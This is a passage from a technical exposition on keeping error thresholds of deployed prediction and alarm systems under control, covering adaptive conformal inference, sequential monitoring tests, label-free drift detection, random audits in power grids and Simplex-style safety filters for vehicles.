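where eₜ is 1 if the system failed on case t and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a limit of 10% and a step size of 0.005, a failure lowers the level by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one failure. A lower level means a lower threshold and more caution. Below 0 the system flags everything, and above 1 it accepts everything.

Gibbs and Candès wrote the rule for predicted ranges. A failure there is a true value that falls outside the range, and an infinitely wide range corresponds to flagging everything. The simplest version for an alarm system counts only dangerous cases, so the failure rate is the miss rate.

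The proof adds up the updates over n cases. Every level between the first and the last cancels, which is why mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. If F is the number of failures, what remains is aₙ₊₁ = a₁ + γ(αn − F), or

F/n − α = (a₁ − aₙ₊₁) / (γn).

The level can't drift far. Once it is below 0, the system flags everything and cannot fail, so the next step is upwards. Since each step is smaller than γ, the level never falls below −γ. For the same reason it never rises above 1 + γ, because a system that accepts every dangerous case fails every time. The failure rate therefore differs from the limit by at most

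[max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ] / (γn),

which shrinks to zero as n grows. The proof assumes nothing about the data, so it holds even if an adversary chooses every case.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on daily share prices, predicting a range for each day's volatility with a 10% limit and a step size of 0.005. Over windows of 500 days, the failure rate varied about as much as it would if each day's range failed independently with a probability of 10%, which gives a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. With a fixed level, the ranges for the mortgage company Fannie Mae failed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis. They show results for four stocks, all ones where the fixed level clearly failed, but the adaptive rule did well on all twelve they examined.

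They also predicted vote totals in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. The fixed method failed too often whenever the count reached a new time zone, while the adaptive method's failure rate stayed near 10%.

### What a good long-run average can hide

With a step size of 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the bound on the deviation is about 0.18 after 1,000 cases and 0.018 after 10,000. Most of that allowance is for failure rates below the limit. After 1,000 cases, the failure rate can exceed the limit by at most 2.1 percentage points, because the level can fall only about 0.1 before the system flags everything.

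This more favourable bound applies only when counting from the start. If the level has climbed to 1 during a period with few failures, the next 1,000 cases can include about 300 failures. For example, 1,800 successes in a row raise the level from 0.1 to 1, and the system can then fail 223 times in a row before the level drops below 0. The failure rate over all 2,023 cases is still only 11%. If the next 8,000 cases fail at a rate of 10%, the overall rate falls to 10.2%. Calibration on recent cases normally keeps the level much closer to the limit, but the guarantee does not rule out this sequence.

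An operator can reduce the danger by capping the level. The bound on excess failures depends only on the lower end of the range, so a cap doesn't weaken it. With a cap of 0.2, the longest possible run of failures is 45, and any 1,000 cases contain at most 41 failures more than the limit allows. However, the cap may keep the system more cautious than necessary when conditions improve.

A miss rate of exactly 10% can also come from a useless system, such as one that ignores the score and accepts every tenth dangerous case. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) reports a related problem with electricity prices, where adaptive methods failed more often than intended on the forecasts an analyst had selected because they followed a low price.

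*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) therefore also reports the worst deviation in any 100 or 250 consecutive cases. This is a sensible supplement to the average, although the worst of many short windows will show a large deviation by chance even when nothing is wrong.

### Choosing how fast to react

A small step size makes the threshold slow to adjust to a sudden change, but a large one makes it overreact to chance. With a 10% limit and a step size of 0.1, two failures in a row lower the level from 0.1 to −0.08, and the system flags the next nine cases regardless of their scores. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) reports a similar overreaction in predictions of Amazon's share price with the same step size. The failure rate stayed very close to 10%, but only because the method frequently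 gave infinitely wide ranges.

The best step size depends on how fast conditions change, which the operator rarely knows. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run eight copies of the rule at once, with step sizes that double from 0.001 to 0.128. After each case, they penalize each copy in proportion to the distance between its level and the highest level that would have avoided a failure. At a 10% limit, the penalty for a given distance is nine times as large when the level was not cautious enough as when it was too cautious. The system uses an average of the eight levels that gives more weight to copies with low recent penalties.

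In one simulation, the average of the data swung between −0.075 and 0.075, then between −1.5 and 1.5, then within the narrow range again. An earlier method for combining step sizes gave old and recent penalties similar weight. It was slow to increase its step size when the large swings began, and never reduced it when they ended. The new method increased its step size sooner and reduced it after the large swings ended. On stable data it was slightly worse, because it never stops adjusting.

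Gibbs and Candès also checked whether their method just alternates between too much and too little caution. They grouped the days in their stock data by the level in use and found a failure rate close to 10% in most groups. A method that only reacted to its last mistake would fail too rarely at low levels and too often at high ones. The long-run failure rate can differ slightly from the limit, but they found the difference too small to matter in their examples.

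### Correcting predictable errors

All these updates wait for failures before reacting. Conformal PID control, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani named after a standard controller in engineering, adds a forecast. It has three parts:

- the first moves the threshold itself after each case, which avoids the sudden jumps to infinite ranges;
- the second keeps a running total of failures above the limit and corrects more strongly as the total grows;
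- the third is a separate model that predicts the next errors from patterns in earlier ones.

Angelopoulos and colleagues applied PID control to the official four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. The true number should have fallen outside the forecast range in 20% of weeks. In one ten-week stretch of the winter of 2020–21, it fell outside the original range eight times and the range adjusted by PID control three times. The third part of PID control, an extra model, had learned from forecasting errors in other states, where the wave arrived at about the same time. Ten weeks in one state is little evidence, but they report similar improvements for New York and Texas. They also warn that the extra model adds noise when the errors have no pattern, as happened with some of their Amazon forecasts.

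No refinement of this kind can guarantee the failure rate at each step. Without assumptions about the data, the next case might be unlike all earlier ones, and only an infinite range is certain to cover it.

### Settling down when conditions are stable

With a constant step size, the threshold keeps moving even if conditions never change. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that on stable, independent data the threshold reaches both extremes infinitely often, so that at some moments every case would fail and at others none would. With a step as small as 0.005, reaching either extreme would take a very long time, but smaller fluctuations continue throughout.

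Their remedy is to shrink the step size over time, for example in proportion to 1/t^0.6, where t is the number of cases so far. On stable data with a fixed model, the threshold then converges to the correct one. The long-run guarantee for arbitrary data still holds but is weaker. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the deviation after n cases is at most (1 + first step) / (last step × n). With steps of 0.5/t^0.6, this bound is 7.5 percentage points after 10,000 cases, compared with 2.0 for a constant step of 0.005.

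After a sudden change, tiny steps take a long time to correct the threshold. The operator can reset the steps to a larger size, and the deviation still shrinks to zero if resets are rare enough and the steps don't decay too quickly. Resetting the steps this way requires a way to detect changes.

### Adjusting actions directly

A wrong prediction matters only if it leads to a bad decision. A robot that misjudges the path of a distant pedestrian does not need to stop. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore apply the update to a setting that controls how boldly the system acts. If λ is this setting, ℓ the loss from the last action and ε the limit on the average loss, then

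new λ = λ + η(ε − ℓ),

where η is the step size. The proof is the same telescoping sum, but it needs a safe setting to replace "flag everything". The system must have a value of λ at or below which its average loss stays within the limit over any K steps. K can be larger than 1 because a moving vehicle, for instance, cannot stop at once. If λ starts at λ₁ and the safe value is λₛ, the average loss after n steps is at most

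ε + [(λ₁ − λₛ)/η + K] / n.

In a simulation based on a video of a busy university campus, a robot had to cross a junction while keeping an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. The researchers compared planners with several step sizes:

| Planner | Time to goal | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | yes |
| Avoids ranges from adaptive conformal inference | 24.7–27.2 s | 0.08–0.80 m | yes, at all three step sizes |
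| Adjusts actions, smallest step size | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | yes |
| Adjusts actions, three larger step sizes | 16.2–17.4 s | 1.12–1.27 m | no |
| Always uses the cautious setting | never arrived | 2.27 m | no |

The ranges from adaptive conformal inference sometimes grew so wide that the robot had to stand still, and pedestrians in the video then walked into it. Adjusting actions worked better in this test, which used only one video. The test also shows that a limit on an average allows some close approaches. In the three successful runs, the robot's average distance from pedestrians was well above two metres, but it was within about 1.8 metres of one for a tenth of the time.

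In a second simulation, the update controlled the speed of a conveyor belt from which a robot picked up items. The chance of a failed grasp was 0.2 times the speed, so a 5% limit implied a speed of 0.25. The update did not use this formula, but over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps each, it kept the average failure rate within the limit and performed about as well as a rule that did.

### When outcomes arrive late

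If an outcome arrives ten cases late, the system has made nine more decisions before it can react to the first. El Halabi and Brandt show that the delayed rule behaves like ten separate updates, with cases 1, 11 and 21 sharing one level, cases 2, 12 and 22 another, and so on. Each level gets only a tenth of the data. With the earlier settings, the bound on the deviation after 10,000 cases rises from 0.018 to 0.18, and a run of failures that starts at a level of 0.1 can last for 230 cases instead of 23.

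Whether a delay matters depends on how long past errors remain informative. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time the correlation between errors takes to fall to about 37%. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.95, that time is about 20 steps. After a delay of 10 steps the correlation is still 0.60, but after 40 it is only 0.13, and the feedback reflects conditions that have largely passed. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when the errors themselves were correlated, but less well when only the size of the errors persisted or when conditions switched between states.

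Another method, from *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), updates the level whenever an outcome arrives and discards outcomes more than D rounds late. Some constants in its guarantee grow by a factor of D. The experiments include only the shortest delay, so they don't show how well the method handles longer ones.

### When the system sees only some outcomes

A bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was harmless. Suppose the 10,000 cases in the screening example are payments. Customers report the 10 frauds that got through, but the bank doesn't know how many of the 585 blocked payments were fraudulent. The miss rate is 10% if 90 of them were, but 50% if only 10 were. The bank cannot tell which is true, so it cannot update a threshold to control the miss rate.

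A bank that never learns whether the payments it blocked were fraudulent can still control missed frauds as a share of all payments. A blocked payment can't be a missed fraud, so the bank records a 0 for it. The guarantee's upper bound still holds, because it requires only that the system can't miss a fraud when it flags every payment. However, the bank has to adjust the threshold directly, because it lacks the labelled cases to recalibrate at each new level. Running several step sizes at once is also harder, because the penalties depend on what would have happened at other levels. The update in conformal decision theory needs only the loss from the action the system took.

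*Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) studies a system that picks a low-cost set of options and receives outcomes only for those options. Its adaptive update meets a target for how often at least one option succeeds, on average and for any sequence of data. The method fits one-sided feedback well when the target depends only on the chosen options, but a miss rate also depends on rejected cases.

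To estimate the miss rate, the bank has to find out whether some of the blocked payments were fraudulent. If it released a random 5% of them, about 29 payments, it would expect 4 or 5 to be frauds. Multiplying the number found by 20 gives an estimate of all the frauds it had blocked, with a standard error of about 41 around the true 90. The experiment would raise the number of missed frauds from 10 to about 14 or 15. Investigating the same payments without releasing them takes staff time but lets no additional fraud through, and it is the only acceptable choice if a released case could kill someone.

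*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) analyses systems that request outcomes in only some rounds. Its bound on expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks. When outcomes arrive up to n rounds late, the method runs n copies of itself in turn. This multiplies the bound by the cube root of n, so a delay of eight rounds doubles the bound. The method still requires someone who can find out the outcome when the system requests it.

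Missing reports about accepted cases are more dangerous, because software may count a missing report as a success. If people report only half of all failures, an update with a 10% limit brings the reported failure rate to 10% and the true rate to 20%. If nobody reports anything, the level rises from 0.1 to 1 over 1,800 cases, and the system then accepts everything.

### Manipulated feedback and blind scores

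Anyone who controls the reports can control the threshold. If an attacker reports every accepted payment as fraud, a system that limits failures to 10% of all payments will soon accept only about one payment in ten. If an attacker suppresses fraud reports, the system will accept more payments.

A fraudster could also loosen the threshold without false reports. With the same limit, they could send 1,800 harmless payments to raise the level to 1, then up to 223 fraudulent ones, and the long-run guarantee would still hold throughout. A cap on the level limits this attack, and a separate level for each customer would prevent one customer's harmless payments from loosening the threshold for another's. Checking a random sample of reports helps against false ones, provided the attacker can't influence the checks.

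Even accurate, immediate feedback cannot make up for a score that doesn't detect the danger. In the stock experiment, Gibbs and Candès also tried a score that did not adjust for the market's current volatility, and the failure rate swung much further from 10%. If a new kind of fraud gets the same scores as ordinary payments, keeping its miss rate at 10% requires blocking 90% of ordinary payments, or 8,910 of the 9,900 in the example. Updating can find the threshold that does this, but blocking fewer payments at the same miss rate requires a better score.

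## Testing in operation whether a threshold still holds

Updating a threshold after every outcome keeps the long-run failure rate near its limit, but it can hide that the system has stopped working well. An operator can instead keep the threshold fixed and test, as outcomes arrive, whether the failure rate is still within the limit. In this section, an alarm is a warning about the threshold, not about a single case.

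### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error probability keeps that error rate only if the operator looks at the data once. If the operator tests each week's cases separately for a year and the failure rate stays exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If each test uses all the data so far, this chance grows more slowly because successive results are similar, but a false alarm is still almost certain eventually.

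In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) used simulations to test a standard confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong about that often when they calculated it once per dataset. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of datasets in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

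Dividing the error probability among the tests restores the guarantee. For example, the i-th test can get a share proportional to 1/i². But this ignores the overlap between the tests' data, so each test becomes stricter than necessary and real failures take longer to detect.

### Betting against the limit

A sequential test allows the operator to look after every case. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that the failure rate is above the limit α. Each case multiplies the money by

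1 + λ(e − α),

where e is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and λ, between 0 and 1/α, sets the size of the bet. If the chance of failure is at most α, no bet has a positive expected gain. The operator raises an alarm when the money reaches 1/δ.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. Suppose δ = 0.05 and the gambler, who starts with one unit, stops and raises the alarm on reaching 20. If the threshold still holds, no bet has a positive expected gain, so the gambler ends with at most one unit on average. Reaching 20 more than 5% of the time would push that average above one.

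With a 10% limit and λ = 10/9, a failure doubles the money and a success costs a ninth of it. One possible sequence is:

| Cases so far | Failures so far | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 29 | 7 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 8 | 19.2 |
| 31 | 9 | 38.4 (alarm) |

A single test planned in advance for 30 cases would have rejected the limit more easily, because a system with a 10% failure rate has only a 0.8% chance of eight or more failures in 30 cases. The bet requires stronger evidence because the results are checked after every case.

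If the true failure rate is 20%, this bet takes between 67 and 83 cases on average to raise an alarm. If the rate is 12%, it tends to lose money and will probably never raise one. The best bet for a 12% rate does raise an alarm, but takes at least 1,400 cases on average. An operator who doesn't know how large the rise will be can divide the money among bets of several sizes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay is shorter when a shift does more harm.

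The guarantee holds only if the next case's chance of failure is at most α, whatever happened in earlier cases. Neighbouring video frames break this condition, so the operator should count each whole recording as one case, as in calibration.

A long period with a low failure rate delays later alarms. After 1,000 cases with a 5% failure rate, the gambler has almost nothing left, so if the rate then jumps to 20%, it takes about 1,800 more cases to raise an alarm. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure shortens this delay by starting a new one-unit bet with every case and raising an alarm when the total across all bets reaches some number c. It will eventually raise a false alarm. But while the failure rate is within the limit, the total grows by at most one unit per case on average, so the average time to a false alarm is at least c cases.

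### Comparing the new failure rate with the old one

Podkopaev and Ramdas also test whether failures have become more common. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the old failure rate and a lower bound on the new one that remains valid however often the operator checks it. They raise an alarm when the lower bound on the new rate exceeds the upper bound on the old rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Each bound is allowed to be wrong with probability at most δ/2.

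The tolerance lets harmless shifts pass without an alarm, but uncertainty about the old rate further increases the rise needed to trigger one. In one simulation with 1,000 old cases, the upper bound on the old rate was about 2.5 percentage points above the observed rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, an alarm therefore required evidence that the new rate was at least about 7.5 points above the old observed rate.

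They tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit within the image consistently raised the alarm, although to a person this is arguably the mildest. In another test, on a system that lists possible labels for photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently raised the alarm. A test that only compared old and new images could have raised an alarm for every distortion.

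### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses bets on the size of the model's errors. For each new case with a known outcome, it calculates p, the share of reference cases with a larger error. If conditions have not changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A bet on larger errors can multiply the gambler's money by 1.5 − p, which gains 48% when p is 0.02 and loses 40% when p is 0.9.

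By itself, this bet also wins when a harmless shift changes the errors. WATCH therefore estimates weights for the reference cases, as in the correction for covariate shift. If the weights account for the change, the gambler stops winning. A second bet on the inputs alone helps to identify the cause:

| Bet on the inputs | Weighted bet on the errors | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | Does not win | The inputs changed, and the weights correct for it |
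| Wins | Wins | The inputs changed too much for the weights to correct |
| Does not win | Wins | The relation between input and outcome changed |

The second row is ambiguous, because both bets can also win when the inputs and their relation to the outcome change together.

Prinster and colleagues shifted survey data about medical spending in a way that kept the failure rate of the predicted ranges within its 10% limit. The unweighted bet raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH raised none and its ranges became narrower. On photographs, WATCH raised no alarm at two milder levels of altered brightness but raised one at the most severe level.

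WATCH also detected changes in the relation between input and outcome quickly. With a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, it took 116 to 190 cases on average on three datasets, compared with 537 to 803 for the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. Part of the difference arises because WATCH can respond to any unexplained change in the errors, even an improvement, while the other method needs evidence that failures have become more common. When Prinster and colleagues set both methods to average 20,000 cases before a false alarm, WATCH took 102 to 156 cases and the other method took 111 to 193, with almost no difference on one dataset.

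The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the estimated weights are correct. It also assumes that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. The original proof omitted this, and a later revision added it. The covariate-shift test in the experiments meets the second assumption.

### Monitoring without outcomes

When outcomes arrive late or never, an operator can still monitor the inputs and the model's behaviour. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a method that measures disagreement among models that all fit the training data. Such models tend to agree on familiar inputs, where the training data largely determine the answer. On unfamiliar inputs they can differ widely, and when two answers conflict, at least one is wrong.

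D3M first trains a network whose last layer represents a distribution of possible models. It then repeatedly draws small samples of held-out familiar inputs. For each sample, it generates many sets of predictions from the distribution of models and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main prediction. These rates form a reference distribution. In operation, D3M calculates the same maximum disagreement rate for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if that rate falls in, for example, the top 10% of the reference distribution. With no shift, about 10% of batches therefore cause a false alarm.

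Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that needs the original training data and trains additional models during operation. The table shows how often each method detected a shift known to harm accuracy:

| Shift | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
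| Newly collected everyday photographs | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

D3M needed less compute to run, but its results were noisy. On the heart data with 50 inputs, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

They also tried D3M on a model that predicts which hospital patients will die within 14 days. They first trained the model on records from before 2018. Its accuracy barely fell in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to groups with more older patients, accuracy fell and D3M raised alarms.

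The theory behind D3M covers an idealised, two-class version of the method. It assumes that the shift is limited in size and that the true rule linking inputs to outcomes stays the same. If that rule is unchanged, a rise in errors means that at least one well-fitting model, the true rule itself, disagrees with the deployed model more often.

The converse, that more disagreement implies more errors, is less secure. To prove it, Nguyen and colleagues require disagreement with some model to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ bounds the total variation distance and ε is the deployed model's original error rate. But disagreement with a given model can rise by at most κ, because no event can become more likely by more than the total variation distance. The condition therefore can't hold for any real shift. The experiments show that disagreement is still useful as a warning, but it doesn't prove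 that accuracy has fallen.

### Why no label-free method works for every shift

A monitor without outcome data cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the inputs look the same. Even when the inputs do change, the data it has can be consistent with different failure rates.

Suppose the earlier detector, which gave 30% of new cases a score of 0.8 and the rest 0.2, flags the cases that score 0.8 and accepts the rest. Under covariate shift, a fifth of the accepted cases are dangerous, so the system misses dangers in 14% of all cases. Under label shift, about 17% of all cases are dangerous and the system misses a fifth of those, or 3.3% of all cases. The inputs and scores are identical in both situations, so a method that uses only them can't give the right answer in both.

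*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that every method of estimating accuracy without new outcomes depends on some assumption about the shift. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the usual assumption is that the relation between input and outcome has not changed.

A hospital study shows that changes in the data can be only loosely related to a model's performance. Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, monitored 90,581 chest X-ray examinations in Boston from July 2019 to June 2021. Their drift measure compares the last 30 days with a reference period, using the images, the accompanying records and the model's outputs. It rose sharply when COVID-19 arrived and never returned to its earlier range.

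Merkow and colleagues then checked how often the model's AUROC stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average. For an enlarged heart, it did so in 71% of 30-day periods when drift was low, but in only 5% when drift was high. For lung opacity, the share fell from 83% to 10%, but there the model had improved. For fluid around the lungs, AUROC stayed within the range in 89% of high-drift periods. They conclude that high drift is a sensitive but not specific sign of changed performance, and suggest using it to prompt a check of the model's accuracy.

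The 30-day window also delayed the alarm because at first it contained mostly older examinations. The measure crossed its threshold about 27 days after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency.

### Random audits in a power grid

An audit determines the true outcome for a random sample of current cases, including ones the system would accept. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) applies audits to electricity grids. Grid operators want to know whether the loss of any single line would overload another. A full power-flow study shows this for one outage, but running it for every possible outage takes time. A quick linear estimate gives each outage a risk score, so operators can skip studies of outages with low scores.

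Manoharan set a 15% limit on the share of skipped outages that would cause an overload. He tested three public grid models with 118, 300 and 1,354 nodes (the largest is PEGASE). A fixed threshold calibrated on past data worked on the 300-node grid. On the other two, the share of skipped outages that would cause an overload reached 50% to 86% when the grid came under stress.

Adaptive conformal inference, the updating rule from the previous section, did better but still failed. On PEGASE under stress, the score predicted no overload for 97% of the outages that would have caused one. Even among the outages with the lowest scores, many were dangerous, so no threshold could bring the overload rate among skipped outages below about 50%. Meeting the limit would have required skipping no outages.

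The audited method starts afresh for each operating point, meaning the current pattern of demand, generation and connections:

1. The cheap estimate scores every possible outage.
2. The operator draws a random sample of outages and runs the full study on each.
3. Learn then Test, applied to this sample, finds the highest threshold below which the overload rate is within the limit.
4. The operator runs the full study on every outage above the threshold and skips the remaining ones below it.

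Learn then Test stops at the first threshold that does not pass, so the starting point matters. If it starts with only the lowest-scoring outage, as the published algorithm appears to specify, there is far too little evidence to pass and the operator has to study every outage. Starting at a rank chosen before the audit, such as the 150 lowest scores, avoids this without weakening the guarantee.

The guarantee requires only that the sample be random and independent of which outages are dangerous, and that the full study give the right answer about overloads. It holds even if the score is useless and however conditions change between operating points, because the current outages form a fixed list and the operator's random draw makes the sample representative of that list. A poor score leads to more full studies without increasing failures.

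With probability at least 1 − δ, the overload rate among all outages below the threshold, including those in the sample, is within the limit α. Because the operator has already studied the sampled outages, the rate among the skipped ones can be slightly higher, up to α/(1 − f), where f is the audited share of outages below the threshold. For example, if α is 15% and f is 20%, the rate among skipped outages can be as high as 18.75%.

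At a 15% limit and δ = 0.1, the sample needs at least 15 outages below the threshold, with no overloads among them. Manoharan tried eight sample sizes and chose the cheapest after seeing the results, so he divided δ by eight, which raises the minimum to 27. The results for single operating points were:

| Grid | Possible outages | Outages that would cause an overload | Outages needing a full study | Overloads among skipped outages |
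|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 nodes | 173 | 63% | 71% | 1.2% |
| 300 nodes | about 268 | 4% | 25% | 0.5% |
| PEGASE | about 1,749 | 34% | 23% or 47% | 0.3% |

The paper gives two figures for PEGASE in different places, and only one of them, 47%, fits its overall claim that the method saves 29% to 75% of studies. On the 300-node grid, the saving cuts computing time from about three seconds to 0.8 seconds.

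To check the probability in the guarantee, Manoharan repeated the audit on thousands of larger groups, each with about 1,000 outages. The overload rate among skipped outages exceeded 15% in 5.8% of groups on the 118-node grid and in none on the other two grids. These results are within the 10% limit set by δ.

He also replaced the usual way of running the 300-node grid with a controller that minimised cost and ignored possible outages. The share of outages that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%. A fixed threshold let through 16.6%, slightly over the limit. The audited method let through 4.3% but needed full studies for 84% of outages, so most of the saving disappeared.

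Stricter limits also reduce the saving. At a 5% limit, the 118-node grid needs a full study of every outage, and at 1%, the method saves studies only on the PEGASE grid. Because the method controls a rate, a skipped outage can still be disastrous. Manoharan suggests always studying the outages with the worst consequences. The guarantee does not cover voltage problems, and he has not yet tested the method with a controller that learns.

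### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Delay | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential alarm | Until enough failures have occurred and become known | Low if outcomes arrive anyway | Failures that nobody reports |
| Label-free monitor | Short, apart from the time needed to fill a window | Mostly computing | Changes that leave inputs and scores looking normal |
| Random audit | None if it finishes before the decision, otherwise as long as sampling takes | A true answer for every sampled case | Failures too rare to appear in the sample |

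The power grid suits audits unusually well because a simulation shows the outcome before anything happens. In most systems, people have to check accepted cases afterwards, and misses among them are rare. In the screening example, suppose the scores of dangerous cases move closer to those of harmless ones, and misses rise from 10 to 36 per 10,000 cases. If the system handles 10,000 cases a day and people audit 100 of the accepted ones each day, they find a miss about once every ten days before the change and once every three days after it. Even a sequential test with the best bet for this change takes two to three weeks on average to raise an alarm. By then the system has missed several hundred more dangerous cases than it would have without the change.

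A label-free monitor would not necessarily be faster, because the number of flagged cases falls only from 585 to 559 a day, a drop about the size of an ordinary daily fluctuation.

Auditing more of the accepted cases just below the threshold would find misses sooner if the score still ranks cases well. The operator would have to weight the results to estimate the overall rate. Some of the audit should still cover the lowest scores, because that is where most of the dangerous outages were on PEGASE under stress.

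### After an alarm

An alarm is evidence that the failure rate has risen, but the cause is rarely clear from the alarm alone. Lowering the threshold is the quickest response, and it usually reduces misses if the score still ranks cases well and people can handle the extra work. If dangerous cases have the lowest scores, the operator needs a fallback that does not depend on the score, such as checking every case or stopping the service. The operator should decide in advance who can order the fallback, so that the system does not keep running while people discuss the alarm.

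If the score is still useful, the next step is recalibration. This should use newly collected cases, because those that set off the alarm tend to exaggerate the failure rate, since the test stopped just when failures had become unusually frequent. If no threshold meets the limit at an acceptable workload, the remaining choices are to retrain the model or withdraw it. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest running a model in the background, where its output affects no decisions, while people check it.

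A confirmed rise in failures does not always call for a new threshold. *Deciding When to Decide* points out that losses can rise while the current decision is still the best available, and that a better decision can appear even when losses have not changed. If dangerous cases become more common but the score still gives the correct probability that each case is dangerous, the threshold that minimises losses stays the same, though a limit on total misses may still require a lower one.

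A test may have raised no alarm simply because there is too little evidence. If the obstacle detector's miss rate doubled from one in 50,000 to two in 50,000, a sequential test at δ = 0.05 would need at least 390,000 obstacles on average to raise an alarm, or about 7,800 hours of driving. A large fleet could drive that many hours in a day, but someone would still have to find out which obstacles the cars had missed.

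## Thresholds in control systems

In a car, drone or aircraft, a threshold can determine which of two controllers controls the vehicle. A capable but unproven controller, such as a neural network, does so most of the time. A monitor continually calculates a measure of safety, and when that measure falls to the threshold, a simple, well-tested backup takes over. Higher values mean less danger, so raising the threshold makes the system more cautious, unlike raising a threshold on a risk score.

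Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777 flies with a complex controller, while a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that earlier design.

The threshold has to make the monitor switch to the backup while the system is still in the recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can keep it safe. A car one metre from a wall at full speed has not crashed yet, but it is already outside this region because no controller can prevent the crash.

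### A braking example

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. Its backup controller brakes at 6 m/s², and braking starts 0.5 seconds after the decision to switch to the backup. The car travels 10 m during the delay and about 20²/(2 × 6) = 33 m while braking, so the decision must come when the car is more than 43 m from the obstacle.

At 10 m/s the same calculation gives 13 m, and at 30 m/s it gives 90 m. A fixed threshold of 43 m would brake needlessly early in slow traffic and much too late on a motorway. A better safety measure is the distance that would be left after stopping,

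d − vτ − v²/(2a),

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, τ the delay and a the braking. The backup takes over when this reaches zero.

The formula is only as good as the numbers in it. If rain halves the braking to 3 m/s², a car that switches at 43 m hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Other errors also matter:

| Actual conditions | Impact speed after switching at 43 m | Distance at which the car should switch |
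|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 0 | 43 m |
| Obstacle 3 m closer than measured | 6 m/s | 46 m |
| Car accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay | 7 m/s | 47 m |
| Braking of 5 m/s² | 8 m/s | 50 m |
| Delay of 1 s | 11 m/s | 53 m |
| Braking of 3 m/s² | 14 m/s | 77 m |

An error of only 3 m causes an impact at 6 m/s because a braking car loses more speed per metre as it slows down. A car braking from 20 m/s loses about 1 m/s in the first 3 m and 6 m/s in the last 3 m.

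The errors also compound. If the obstacle is 3 m closer, the car accelerates during a 1-second delay, and rain halves the braking, the car needs 105 m. Adding the four extra distances from the table to the original 43 m gives only 93 m. But a car that always switched at 105 m would brake for many obstacles that its main controller would have avoided on its own.

The system also needs a rule for when the backup hands control back. If it did so as soon as the safety measure rose above zero, the two controllers might alternate several times a second. A second, higher threshold prevents this. For example, the backup could take over at zero and hand back control only above 10 m.

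### Reachability and control barrier functions

Few systems have a recovery region as simple as a car's on a straight road. Engineers use safety filters for the general problem. In the unified account proposed by Hsu, Hu and Fisac, every filter has a monitor that evaluates proposed commands and an intervention that replaces unsafe ones. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that uses this division, the main approaches differ in how they assess safety. *Safety with Agency* (2025) lists reachability analysis, control barrier functions and predictive control among the methods the account covers.

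Reachability analysis works backwards from failure. It first marks all failure states, such as collisions. Then it marks every state from which, whatever the controller does, a disturbance such as wind could push the system into a marked state in the next step. It repeats this until there are no new states to mark. The controller can avoid failure from any state that remains unmarked.

A value function stores the result as one number per state, positive where failure is avoidable. The filter lets the main controller act while this number is positive and switches to the safety controller when it falls to zero. This interferes as little as possible, but it lets the system reach the limit of the safe region before the filter intervenes forcefully.

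The calculation becomes too large as variables are added. With 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 states and six give a trillion. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes progress on larger systems using methods such as neural networks that approximate the value function. If the approximation can be off by up to e, the filter has to switch at e instead of zero, and e is hard to know for states unlike those in the training data.

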